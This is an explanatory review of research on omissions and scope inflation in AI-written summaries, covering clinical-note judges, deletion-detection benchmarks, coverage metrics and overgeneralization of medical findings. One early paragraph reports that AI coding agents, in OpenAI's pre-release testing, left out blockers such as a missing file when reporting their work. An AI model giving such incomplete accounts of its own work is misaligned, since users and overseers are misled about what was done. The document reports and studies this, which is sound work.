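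Any count of omissions depends on how complete a note has to be. When the team varied its standard, the share of notes flagged ranged from 27.8% to 96.5%. An auditor with a longer list of required facts will find more omissions but no more fabrications, so the percentages from different audits are hard to compare, although omissions were common in all of them.

Omission also occurs when the source is a video. *Failures to surface harmful contents in video large language models* (2026) reports that AI models rarely mention harmful content inserted into a video, although human viewers can plainly see it.

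An AI system can also leave things out when it reports on its own work. Here the source is the record of what the system did, and the output is its report to the user. A report that lists only the completed steps can be accurate in every sentence and still lead the user to believe the whole job is done. OpenAI tested for such omissions before releasing two models in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

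### Finding a deletion with both texts in hand

A detector that checks only the claims in a summary cannot notice a missing one. One might expect a capable language model to notice it when given both texts and asked what is missing. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested this with 14 models on the easiest version of the problem, where the shorter text is an exact copy of the longer one with some lines deleted.

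AbsenceBench tests whether models can identify lines deleted from poems, sequences of numbers, and code changes from GitHub. The model receives each original document and a copy with about 10% of the lines removed, and must list the missing lines. An ordinary file-comparison program could do this perfectly. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, had an average F1 of 71.2%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 69.6% with reasoning, and GPT-4.1 reached only 49.3%. On the code changes, no model exceeded 40%.

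The researchers also tested whether three of the models struggled with deletions specifically or just with comparing long texts. Instead of deleting lines, they inserted lines about Harry Potter at the same rate and asked the models to find them. All three scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the code changes. With deleted lines, the same models scored between 30% and 74% on the poems.

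Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which these models relate one part of a text to another. Roughly, the model computes a "key" for every token in its input, then processes each token by comparing it with the keys and drawing information from those that match best. An inserted line has keys that can match, but a deleted line has none, so the model can detect the gap only indirectly, by working through the original and failing to find a counterpart for one of its lines.

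To test this idea, the researchers put a marker in the shortened text wherever a line was missing, and scores rose by 35.7% on average. The result fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since a marker shows the model where to look and would probably help whatever the cause. The method can't be used to check real summaries, because placing the markers requires already knowing what is missing.

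Reasoning before answering raised scores by 7.9%, but the models wrote about 8,000 extra tokens to do it, more than the average length of the two texts together. The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. The researchers guess that a long gap lets a model recite several missing lines in a row, while scattered gaps keep interrupting it. If that carries over to clinical notes, a single missing allergy in an otherwise complete note would be hard for a model to detect.

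The models in this test date from early 2025, and current ones are far more capable, so the scores are probably out of date. But Fox and colleagues found the gap between insertions and deletions again in 2026, with newer models and a more realistic task.

### The same gap in judges of clinical notes

A clinical note rewords and condenses a conversation, so an evaluator can't compare the two line by line. Developers usually give the transcript and the note to an LLM judge and ask it to flag problems. Fox and colleagues wanted to measure how well such judges notice a missing fact, so they needed notes that were known to lack one.

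The team first considered using the clinician-written notes in public collections of consultations as an answer key. It compared 98 of these notes with their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The average was 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Missing facts made up 56% of all discrepancies in the first collection, so an answer key that treated these notes as complete would itself have had omissions.

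The team therefore had a model list the facts in each transcript without seeing the note, and three other models audited the list. The researchers used the list to repair the note, then planted a single error in a copy. This produced 500 pairs of clean and flawed notes. In 298 pairs the flawed copy lacked a fact, and in the other 202 it had an added or altered one. To check the lists, the team ran the same procedure on consultations it had written itself and recovered 646 of the 650 facts that the human writers had recorded.

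The main measure is paired discrimination, the share of pairs in which the judge scores the flawed note below its clean twin, with ties counting as half. A judge that guesses scores 0.5. This measure is generous to the judge, because a clinic never has a clean twin for comparison. For single notes, the team reports how often a judge flags notes with an omission and how often it wrongly flags clean ones.

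The team tested eight judge designs, one for each combination of three choices: whether the judge checked only that the transcript supported the note or also checked for important omissions, whether it gave a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and whether the team asked it once or combined eight answers. All eight used the same GPT-family model.

The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. The simplest design, which gave a single yes-or-no verdict on support alone, scored 0.500 on omissions. Under the deletion argument, a sound support check should do this, so the results from the four designs that also checked for missing information are more informative. The best of these scored only 0.634. On single notes, it flagged 8.3% of those with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference no larger than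 the noise.

Two of the eight designs were also run on a Gemini-family judge, and they again scored much higher on added or altered content (0.951 and 0.961) than on omissions (0.551 and 0.683). But with this judge, the better design was of some use on single notes, flagging about 20% of those with an omission and wrongly flagging at most 3.6% of clean ones. How badly an open question about missing facts fails therefore depends on the model. Some of the improvement may come from reasoning, which the GPT judge ran without but the Gemini judge could not turn off.

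Physicians, by contrast, don't seem to miss omissions more often than factual errors. Fox's team cites an earlier experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught only between a quarter and a third of the omissions, and about the same share of the factual errors. The comparison is only indicative, because the team ran no human test of its own and reviewing a message is a different task from checking a note against a transcript.

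Fox's contact address is at Composo, a company that evaluates AI output and could gain from evidence that ordinary judges fall short. But the team also tested the faithfulness judge from its own production evaluations, and reports that it scored only 0.518 on omissions. The team has released the benchmark, prompts and judgments, so others can check the result.

### Asking the judge differently

The team tried five ways of improving the judges without changing the basic task. The first three, which were the choices built into the eight designs, were asking about completeness, using a score instead of a verdict, and combining eight answers. Each helped a little, and together they raised paired discrimination on omissions from 0.500 to 0.634.

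Most of this did not help with single notes. The yes-or-no judges that also checked completeness flagged 40% to 42% of notes with an omission, but they also flagged 32% of clean notes. The instruction to check completeness had mostly made them more likely to flag any note. The team also tested a judge on medical texts with physician-labelled errors, all of them substitutions, so there were no omissions to find. Adding the completeness instruction still raised the share of flawed texts it flagged from 87.8% to 96.8%, and the share of correct texts it flagged from 52.8% to 72.9%. At a fixed false alarm rate of 10%, the judge caught the same share of errors with either prompt.

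The fourth remedy was a change of wording. The prompt for the team's production judge stated that "omissions are NOT errors", an obvious possible cause of the missed omissions. Deleting this line did not help, and paired discrimination went from 0.518 to 0.505. Replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised the score to 0.556. The judge then flagged 25.6% of notes with an omission, up from 13.1%, while the false alarm rate stayed at 12.1%. This was the only change of wording that improved detection without raising the false alarm rate, but 0.556 is still much closer to guessing than the judge's 0.89 on added or altered content.

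For the last remedy, the team used GEPA, a program that runs a prompt on examples, uses a language model to analyze the mistakes, and rewrites the prompt. One optimized prompt gained 5.2 points of paired discrimination on the consultations used to select it, but scored 2.3 points lower than the original prompt on consultations that GEPA had not used.

With all of these remedies, the judge must still decide whether anything is missing without a particular fact to look for. In an early run, the optimizer's best prompt addressed this by telling the judge to list the facts in the transcript first and then look for each one in the note. The prompt scored badly at the time because the team, to keep costs realistic, had allowed the judge no reasoning and only a short answer, which left it no room to follow the instruction.

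### Listing the facts first

Once the judge has a list of facts, it can check each one with a closed question, such as "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" The judge then has specific words to search for when a fact is missing, as it does when a claim is fabricated. Fox and colleagues tested two methods that work this way.

The first method is a pipeline. A model extracts about 39 facts from the transcript without seeing the note. A second step removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral. Another step then checks the note for each fact, and the pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent. The second method is the optimizer's early prompt, run again with a large allowance for reasoning. It scores the note out of 10 and flags any note that scores below 10. The results below combine three runs of this prompt by majority vote.

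| Method | Paired discrimination, omissions | Paired discrimination, added or altered content | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes or no, asked once | 0.500 | 0.875 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support and completeness, yes or no, asked eight times | 0.591 | 0.869 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness, scored, asked eight times | 0.634 | 0.939 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
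| Pipeline | 0.795 | 0.661 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Optimizer's prompt with reasoning | 0.670 | 0.978 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Both methods miss most omissions, but they do better on critical ones, where the pipeline catches 39.7% and the prompt 58.9%. The pipeline costs about $0.45 per note, compared with about $0.05 for the prompt, but its flags identify the missing fact and quote the transcript, while the prompt gives only a score. A doctor can act on "the allergy is missing" in seconds, but would have to reread the whole note to act on a score of 9.

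The list of facts accounts for only about a third of the pipeline's improvement over the plain scoring judge. On a subset of 151 pairs, the plain judge had a paired discrimination of 0.570 on omissions. Adding the pipeline's list to the judge's prompt, while still asking for one overall score, raised this to 0.634. Requiring a separate verdict on each fact, as the pipeline does, raised it to 0.786. Extra reasoning also helped, but the judge with both the list and a large reasoning allowance reached only 0.699. Even with the list, the judge without reasoning used only four different scores across all 198 notes in this subset.

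The pipeline appears to have an advantage because it finds omissions in much the same way that the team created them, by listing the facts in a transcript. Its success might show only that the two lists are similar. The team responds that a cruder fact-checking method scored 0.801 on the same pairs, about as well as the pipeline, using different prompts and facts from a different model than the one that built the answer key. The team also gave a physician ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without revealing which verdict came from which, and the physician agreed with the pipeline every time. The physician was one of the study's authors, so the cruder method is the better evidence. Neither result settles whether outside clinicians would consider the deleted facts important omissions, which the team acknowledges is the main open question.

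Omissions were harder to detect in real notes. The team ran both methods on 261 notes from its census, 87 of which had a verified omission. At the original settings, the pipeline flagged 45 of those 87 notes (51.7%), and in 34 of the 45 it named the fact that the census had found missing. It also flagged 22.4% of the notes that the census had cleared. The optimizer's prompt flagged 85.1% of the notes with verified omissions and 44.2% of the cleared notes. Some of the flags on cleared notes may be correct, since a note could meet the census's standard and still omit something. With a new cut-off chosen on the real notes, the prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with verified omissions and 5.2% of the cleared notes.

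### When the fact survives elsewhere in the note

In the clean clinical notes, 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place, so removing a fact completely was difficult, and only 71 of 126 attempts passed the team's checks. The team therefore also built pairs in which it deleted the main statement of a fact but left a full restatement elsewhere.

Both methods fail on these. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes, and the optimizer's prompt flagged 4, about as many as it would wrongly flag in 57 clean notes. The best of the eight ordinary designs had a paired discrimination of 0.526. The fact check is working as intended, since it looks for the fact anywhere in the note and finds it.

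Omission here means leaving out a whole fact, so a note that still states the fact has not omitted it. But in 55 of the 61 pairs of this kind in the full collection, the remaining statement was under a different heading. For example, an allergy might appear in the plan but not in the list of allergies, where a hurried doctor would look. This is closer to misplacement than omission. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section of a note separately, but they have not tested this.

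### Measuring coverage

The pipeline's coverage check tests whether the output keeps each important fact in the source. A support check runs in the other direction and tests whether the source backs each claim in the output. *MemLife* (2026), a study of written "memories" of first-person video, has a prompt for each check. The prompt for correcting unsupported claims includes the rule "A memory that is vague, brief or incomplete is still supported." The coverage prompt tests one fact about the video at a time. To pass, the memory must state the fact or directly entail it, and a vaguer statement without the detail does not count.

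That last rule lets a coverage check find some of the dropped qualifiers that a support check must pass. In the running example, a summary that drops "over 60" fails a coverage check on that fact, because "214 adults" does not entail "214 adults over 60". The opposite happens when a summary strengthens a claim. "Drug A raises the risk of falls" implies that it may do so, so a coverage check on the warning could pass. An evaluator needs both checks, since adding an invented sentence to a summary does not reduce its coverage either. The table above shows the drawback of using only one. The pipeline's paired discrimination on omissions is the second highest that the team measured on the full set of pairs, but its paired discrimination on added or altered content is the lowest in the table.

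To turn the individual answers into a score, an evaluator can give each fact a weight for its importance and compute weighted recall:

R = (sum of the weights of the facts kept) / (sum of the weights of all the facts)

If a summary keeps everything, R is 1. The table applies the formula, with invented weights, to two summaries of the running example. One leaves out the warning about falls, and the other leaves out the number of participants.

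| Fact in the source | Equal weights | Weights for a patient | Weights for a statistician |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial lasted 12 weeks | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| It had 214 participants | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| The participants were over 60 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 58% had lower blood pressure | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| The drug may raise the risk of falls | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| **R without the warning** | 4/5 = 0.80 | 6/10 = 0.60 | 9/10 = 0.90 |
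| **R without the number of participants** | 4/5 = 0.80 | 10/10 = 1.00 | 6/10 = 0.60 |

Both summaries get a perfect score on a support check. Weighting all facts equally shows that each summary omits something, but not which omission is worse. The patient and the statistician need different facts, so their weights rank the two summaries in opposite orders.

Equal weights cause more trouble as the source gets longer, since a good summary then has to drop most of the facts. The cruder method in Fox's study listed about 62 facts per consultation and flagged any note that did not fully cover them all, including 98.7% of clean notes. *Focus On Facts* (2026) trained a text-similarity model to reward texts that keep nearly all of the facts, then used it to compare 1,600 news summaries with their source articles. The correlation between the model's similarity scores and experts' consistency ratings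 was 0.02, down from 0.21 before the training. The paper suggests that the trained model may penalize a faithful summary for keeping only some of the facts.

R is also poor at detecting a single missing fact. When Fox's team averaged the pipeline's verdicts into a coverage score, clean notes averaged 0.953 and notes with an omission averaged 0.929, because one omission barely changes an average over about 38 facts. Flagging notes that scored below a threshold caught 7.6% of those with an omission, at a false alarm rate of 2.1%. Using the same verdicts, the rule "flag the note if any critical fact is absent" caught 20.6% at the same false alarm rate. R is therefore better suited to comparing summarizers over many documents. Whether any heavily weighted fact is missing matters more when deciding if one note is safe to sign.

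Either use requires someone to decide which facts are important. Language models do not agree on this without a written rubric. When two leading models graded the same clinical details for severity, Cohen's kappa was 0.18, close to chance. With a rubric, a different pair of models grading a larger set of details reached 0.66. But a rubric can make grades consistent without making them right. A physician on the team graded ten facts that the pipeline had treated as critical, and at first agreed that only one was. After looking at the context, the physician agreed that six were critical and considered all ten clinically material. The threshold for "critical" also has a large effect on which notes are flagged. When the team extended the rule to supporting facts, the rule caught 59.0% of notes with an omission but also flagged 35.7% of clean notes.

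### Learning the weights from clinicians

An evaluator can study what experts have chosen to include instead of writing down what matters. Lin and colleagues did this for the "brief hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened during a patient's stay. They used 5,000 hospital admissions with summaries that clinicians wrote before AI drafting was widespread.

GPT-5-mini labelled 2.9 million sentences from patients' notes by whether the clinician's summary stated their content, reflected it indirectly or left it out. The researchers then trained a much smaller model to predict the chance that a clinician would include the content of any sentence in a new record. OmitEHR uses this prediction as its measure of importance. It takes the 100 highest-ranked sentences in a record and has a language model check whether the AI-written summary covers each one. Any that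 the summary doesn't cover become candidate omissions.

To test the method, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write summaries for 25 admissions. They compared OmitEHR with a pipeline in which GPT-5-mini graded the importance of every sentence directly. Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates from each method for each admission, without knowing which method produced them.

| | OmitEHR | Importance graded by GPT-5-mini |
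|---|---|---|
| Candidates reviewed | 250 | 250 |
| Confirmed by at least one clinician | 141 (56.4%) | 83 (33.2%) |
| Confirmed by both clinicians | 71 (28.4%) | 17 (6.8%) |

In 24 of the 25 summaries, OmitEHR found at least one omission that both clinicians confirmed. Screening a summary took under 20 seconds and cost $0.03 to $0.13, roughly a sixth of the cost of having a language model grade every sentence. The cost stays about the same for longer records because the language model never checks more than 100 sentences.

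The clinicians often disagreed, and only half of the OmitEHR candidates confirmed by at least one of them were confirmed by both. So there is no single correct set of weights, even among board-certified specialists. The review also included no decoys, such as facts that the summary did cover, so it did not measure how readily the clinicians would confirm any plausible suggestion. They had the full records but judged only the candidates and did not search for other omissions, so the share of all omissions that OmitEHR finds is unknown.

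Another weakness of learning from past summaries is that if clinicians habitually leave out some kind of warning, the model learns to ignore it as unimportant. Fox's audit of clinician-written notes suggests that this could happen in practice, since missing facts were the most common discrepancy. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians' summaries may not capture everything important.

### Changing the source and watching the summary

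OmitEHR still relies on a language model to decide whether a summary covers a given sentence. COVERAGE-TRACE, by Karkehabadi and colleagues, replaces that judgment with an experiment on the source. Someone first chooses a fact, and the method then tests whether a particular summary depends on it.

Suppose the source says that nearly three quarters of primary schools performed well. The method changes this to "nearly two thirds" and leaves the rest of the source and the summary unchanged. A language model then computes the summary's probability given each version of the source. If the summary also says "nearly three quarters", it fits the altered source less well, so its probability should drop. If the summary never mentions the figure, its probability should hardly change.

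For a summary *S* made of *T* tokens s₁, …, s_T and a source *X*, the method uses the average log probability per token:

ℓ(S | X) = (1/T) · Σ log p(sₜ | X, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁)

The effect of changing the fact is Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′), where X′ is the altered source. A large Δ suggests that the summary contains the fact, and a small one suggests an omission. The main version of the method averages Δ over up to three replacements, so that the result depends less on the choice of replacement.

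On 80 pairs of meeting summaries, this version had an AUROC of 0.764–0.825, depending on which of four language models computed the probabilities. The best method that used only the texts, an NLI model checking atomic facts, had an AUROC of 0.640. As a control, the researchers applied each alteration to the wrong example. With a single replacement per fact, this lowered AUROC from 0.713–0.779 to 0.533–0.553, so the signal depends on changing the right fact.

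It also depends on wording. A summary often reuses phrases from its source, so replacing a source phrase with a synonym can lower the summary's probability without changing the meaning. In one example, the method ranked the two summaries correctly when the researchers changed "simple" to "complex" in the source, but changing "simple" to "straightforward" reversed the order. When they subtracted the average effect of such harmless rewording, the AUROC of the single-replacement version fell to between 0.591 and 0.624, no better than the NLI model's 0.640, although four pairs were excluded because they had no usable rewording. Much of the method's apparent advantage may therefore come from shared wording, which would make it least reliable for summaries that paraphrase heavily.

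The test set is small, and an automated check found construction defects in 12 of the 80 pairs, though removing them barely changed the results. Some of the "omissions" only make a detail vaguer, such as "a large share" in place of "nearly three quarters". The method did best on quantities, with an AUROC of 0.888 on 20 pairs, and less well on the reasons for decisions, with 0.719 on 24 pairs. Reasons are harder than numbers to replace with a neat alternative, and a reader who knows what a meeting decided but not why may have lost more than one who is missing a percentage.

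## Scope inflation in summaries of research

A summary can include every finding from a study but omit the limits on whom the findings apply to, at what dose and for how long. Readers may then apply the findings to people the researchers never studied. Most of the evidence on scope inflation comes from summaries of medical research, where these limits help a doctor decide whether a treatment suits a patient.

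### How a finding outgrows its study

The running example limits its result to adults over 60, to 12 weeks and to 58% of the patients. The summary "In a trial, drug A was associated with lower blood pressure in some patients" drops all three limits but still mentions the trial. It is vaguer than the original but doesn't claim more. "Patients on drug A have lower blood pressure" extends the result to patients everywhere. "Doctors should prescribe drug A for high blood pressure" turns the result into advice, which depends on information that one trial seldom provides, such as the drug's price and how it compares with the alternatives.

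Age is one of the easier limits to track, because it appears in a text as words like "children" or "older adults". Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Do Not See Age*, had three fairly small language models summarize the studies behind 44 systematic reviews, articles that combine the research on one question. Each review covered only children, only adults or only older adults. The researchers listed the age-related terms in the review's published abstract and computed the share that the model's summary kept:

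retention = (age terms in both the abstract and the summary) / (age terms in the abstract)

Retention was lowest for reviews of adults, perhaps because writers treat adults as the default and don't state their age. The formula checks coverage of only one kind of qualifier. It compares summaries with the abstracts that the human reviewers wrote, so it doesn't penalize a model for dropping an age limit that the reviewers also dropped.

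### Generic sentences

"Patients on drug A have lower blood pressure" is a generic, a statement about a category without a quantifier such as "some", "most" or "58%". Generics vary widely in how much of the category they fit. In examples from *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), "Squares have four sides" has no exceptions, "Birds fly" holds for most birds, "Ducks lay eggs" holds only for a subclass of ducks, and "Pit bulls attack children" is true of only a small number. People understand these sentences because they already know something about birds and ducks, but someone reading about a new drug has no such knowledge.

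The same paper divides a generic into an operator called Gen, a clause that picks out what the sentence is about, and a clause that gives the property. For the drug, this would be:

Gen x [x takes drug A] [x has lower blood pressure]

If "every" replaces Gen, one patient whose blood pressure stays high refutes the sentence, and if "58% of" replaces it, a count can. With Gen, no particular number of exceptions is enough. Penguins don't refute "Birds fly", and the other 42% of patients don't clearly refute the sentence about drug A. Because generics are hard to falsify, a summary that uses one may contain nothing definitely false. It can still mislead readers, who can't recover the 58% and may assume a much higher figure.

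"Drug A is effective" is even vaguer, because it omits the patients and doesn't specify how large an improvement has to be to count as effective.

### What happened to dulaglutide

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) report a real case in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*. One of the abstracts in their study reported a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide in young people. LLaMA 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, summarized the abstract and called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option".

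| | Conclusion in the abstract | Claim in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Youths with type 2 diabetes, with or without metformin or basal insulin | Youths with type 2 diabetes |
| Dose | 0.75 or 1.5 mg once a week | Missing |
| Duration | 26 weeks | Missing |
| Result | Better control of blood sugar than with a placebo | "effective" |
| Tense | "was superior" | "is" |
| Effect on body mass index | None | Missing |
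| Safety | Missing | "safe" |

Some of these changes are more serious than others. Dropping metformin and insulin matters little, since the trial included patients with and without them. The summary also omits the body mass index result entirely, which would matter to a patient who hoped to lose weight. "Effective" leaves out the comparison with placebo, and a drug can beat a placebo but still do worse than an existing treatment. The conclusion does not mention safety, so any support for "safe" would have to come from elsewhere in the abstract. Twenty-six weeks is also a short time to judge a drug that patients may take for years.

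If the summary had omitted only the dose and duration and still reported the trial in the past tense, a coverage check could have detected the omission, but a support check could not have.

### Ten models and 4,900 summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee measured how often models make changes like these. They had ten models write 4,300 summaries of 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. Some of the models also wrote 600 summaries of 100 full-length medical articles. They tested the six newer models in March 2025, so the results apply to systems that are now several generations old.

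The researchers coded each text, original or summary, for three kinds of generalization in its claims about results:

- **Generic**: the claim covers a whole category and has no quantifier in its subject.
- **Present tense**: the claim describes how things are, where a past-tense claim would describe what happened in one sample.
- **Action-guiding**: the claim recommends something. For example, one abstract described its results as supporting the Mediterranean diet for heart patients, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summary said that the diet "should be considered".

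A text with at least one of these counts as "generalized", and any other text as "restricted". Two researchers did the coding, and Peters and Chin-Yee had a third check it by coding 100 of the texts without knowing who or what had written them. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.79 to 0.95. This was far above the agreement on generality in Wührl and colleagues' study, probably because grammatical form is much easier to recognize than breadth of meaning.

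Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalized conclusion. The table gives the number of summaries of the same 100 abstracts that contained one. The step-by-step prompt included an instruction to take a deep breath and work step by step, and the accuracy prompt included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
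| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |

The study's best-known result, that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralized in 26–73% of cases, is a net figure, calculated by subtracting the original 20 from the numbers in those models' rows. With the simple prompt, LLaMA 3.3 broadened 71 of the 80 abstracts that were restricted to begin with, or nearly nine in ten, and narrowed 2.

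Claude models had the lowest rates overall, and Peters and Chin-Yee report that none differed significantly from the original abstracts. This result is less reassuring for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose count was double that of the abstracts and only one below ChatGPT-4.5's. The article lists ChatGPT-4.5 among the models that did differ significantly, although its p-value of 0.047 is above the study's corrected threshold of 0.025. The two models are better regarded as equal on this evidence.

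The researchers also conclude that newer models tended to do worse. That is true of the LLaMA and Claude models in the table, but OpenAI's show no steady trend, since ChatGPT-4.5 did better than both GPT-4 Turbo and ChatGPT-4o. One explanation the researchers offer, but did not test, is that people who rate answers during training prefer confident, widely applicable ones, so models learn to drop qualifications.

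### Experts, prompts and temperature

For the full-length articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries with summaries of the same 100 articles that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for clinicians. The models' summaries had higher odds of containing a generalized conclusion than the experts' did (odds ratio 4.85, 95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect.

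The article describes this odds ratio of 4.85 as "nearly five times more likely", which is easy to misread as a ratio of probabilities. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 20% gives odds of 0.25. If 20% of the experts' summaries had contained a generalized conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would put the models at about 55%, which is under three times as many. The figure also averages over models with very different results. Against the same expert summaries, the odds ratio was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo and about 29 for DeepSeek. The comparison included no Claude models.

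In summaries of abstracts, asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion compared with the simple prompt (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek's count of such conclusions rose from 46 to 87, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely, just as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one. They tested only one accuracy prompt, which didn't mention scope. An instruction to keep the population, dose, duration and percentage might work better.

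Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's wording is, had a larger effect. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. Many people who use a chatbot through its website cannot change this setting, so the finding mostly helps developers.

### A table that seems not to add up

The article's table of the older models' results by kind of generalization looks inconsistent. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 Turbo overgeneralized in 41 of 200 summaries, but the table also lists 51 summaries in which it changed a non-generic claim into a generic one. The preprint has the same counts.

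The researchers' definition of the total probably explains this. A summary adds to the total only if the original had no generalized conclusion of any kind. Suppose "58% of patients benefit from drug A" in an abstract becomes "Patients benefit from drug A" in the summary. The summary now contains a generic, but the abstract already counted as generalized because it was in the present tense. The change would appear in the row for generics but not in the total. The totals agree with the rest of the article. GPT-4 Turbo broadened 41 texts and narrowed 8, a net increase of 33, which matches the rise in generalized texts from 108 to 141.

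For all eight combinations of model and prompt in the table, the total also equals the number of changes from past to present tense. This would follow if every generic claim and recommendation was in the present tense, because a text would then count as generalized exactly when it had a present-tense claim. If so, the overgeneralization rates for the older models measure how often a summary used the present tense for a result when the abstract had not. The article doesn't give this breakdown for the newer models, which produced the 26–73% range.

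Recommendations contributed little. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 Turbo added one in 5 of the 200 summaries and removed one in 7.

### What newer models do

No one appears to have fully repeated the study on 2026 models. The closest attempt is an informal check by the psychologist Matt Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, who ran the study's three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own article with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The generalizations the study described did not reliably appear. Grawitch calls this single-article test anecdotal.

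Other research on recent models has mixed results. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found no hallucinations or distortions in the 75 answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave about research papers. But 67 of GPT-5's answers omitted something the experts had included, and those omissions could include limits on the findings. In *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, GPT-5 often overstated the strength of evidence. Asked whether an operation on the shoulder blade helps people with muscular dystrophy, it acknowledged that no randomized trials existed but still answered "yes" instead of "no evidence".

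*No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* compared experts' summaries with those of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0. But the source was a consensus statement on knee rehabilitation, and such statements consist largely of general advice, so summaries have less room to broaden the claims. None of this work provides an overgeneralization rate for current models, and the 26–73% range should not be used as one.

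### Whether broader wording misleads anyone

Grawitch mainly objects to the coding, which records changes of grammatical form. A summary can therefore count as an overgeneralization even if most readers would have drawn the same inference from the study. Grawitch argues that abstracts are unusually cautious, that researchers routinely go further in their discussion sections, and that readers expect a summary to include some of that interpretation. By this argument, part of the measured bias is only a difference in how abstracts and summaries are written.

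Peters and Chin-Yee accept that generics and present-tense claims are often justified and can help the public understand science, and they did not assess whether the summaries' broader claims were warranted. They judge a summary against its source, so when a user asks only for a summary of a text, they regard any departure from the text's scope as a problem. A press release from Utrecht University, where Peters works, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, states that the models produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases, although the study measured how broad the conclusions were, not whether they were accurate.

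Some evidence also suggests that abstracts are not always the cautious part of an article. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate how strongly articles stated their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. In medicine, then, a summary that matches the abstract perfectly may still pass on an overstatement. These findings depend on how well the model judges the strength of a claim.

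Comparing a summary with its source shows whether the summary is faithful in scope, but not whether readers come away with a different belief. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested that more directly. They took 18 research conclusions from psychology and medicine and wrote three versions of each, one as a generic, one in the past tense, and one with a hedge such as "might". 192 laypeople and 240 people with advanced degrees rated how broadly each conclusion applied, on a scale from 1 (only the people studied) to 5 (all people). ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 answered the same questions 50 times each.

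Across all groups, including the two models, past-tense conclusions scored 0.36 points lower than generics, and hedged ones 0.30 points lower. The average effect of wording was therefore modest, and the reader's background mattered about as much. Psychologists rated generics 0.32 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers 0.48 lower, while ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 points higher and DeepSeek 0.53 higher. The researchers had predicted that laypeople would give the highest ratings.

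Putting a claim in the past tense lowered psychologists' ratings by about half a point more than laypeople's, which weakens the common advice that past-tense reporting protects the public from overgeneralizing. The survey also asked which wording best reports a significant finding with a medium-sized effect. Of the people who chose one, 64% preferred "This study suggests that…" and 6% preferred the bare generic. The generic made up 52% of ChatGPT-5's answers and 4% of DeepSeek's.

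Readers draw a broader conclusion from a generic than from the past tense, so the coding captures a real difference. But a shift of a third of a point on a five-point scale does not mean that each of the 71 abstracts that LLaMA 3.3 broadened would have misled someone. Participants also saw each conclusion without the surrounding summary, and some may have rated how broad the sentence sounded instead of how broadly they thought the finding applied.

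### Whether detectors flag the step to a generic

No published test seems to have measured whether NLI models or trained support classifiers flag a summary that replaces a counted claim with a generic one. A strict entailment test should reject "Patients on drug A have lower blood pressure", but the people who label training examples could reasonably disagree about it, because it can be read as "some patients", which the source supports, or "nearly all patients", which it doesn't.

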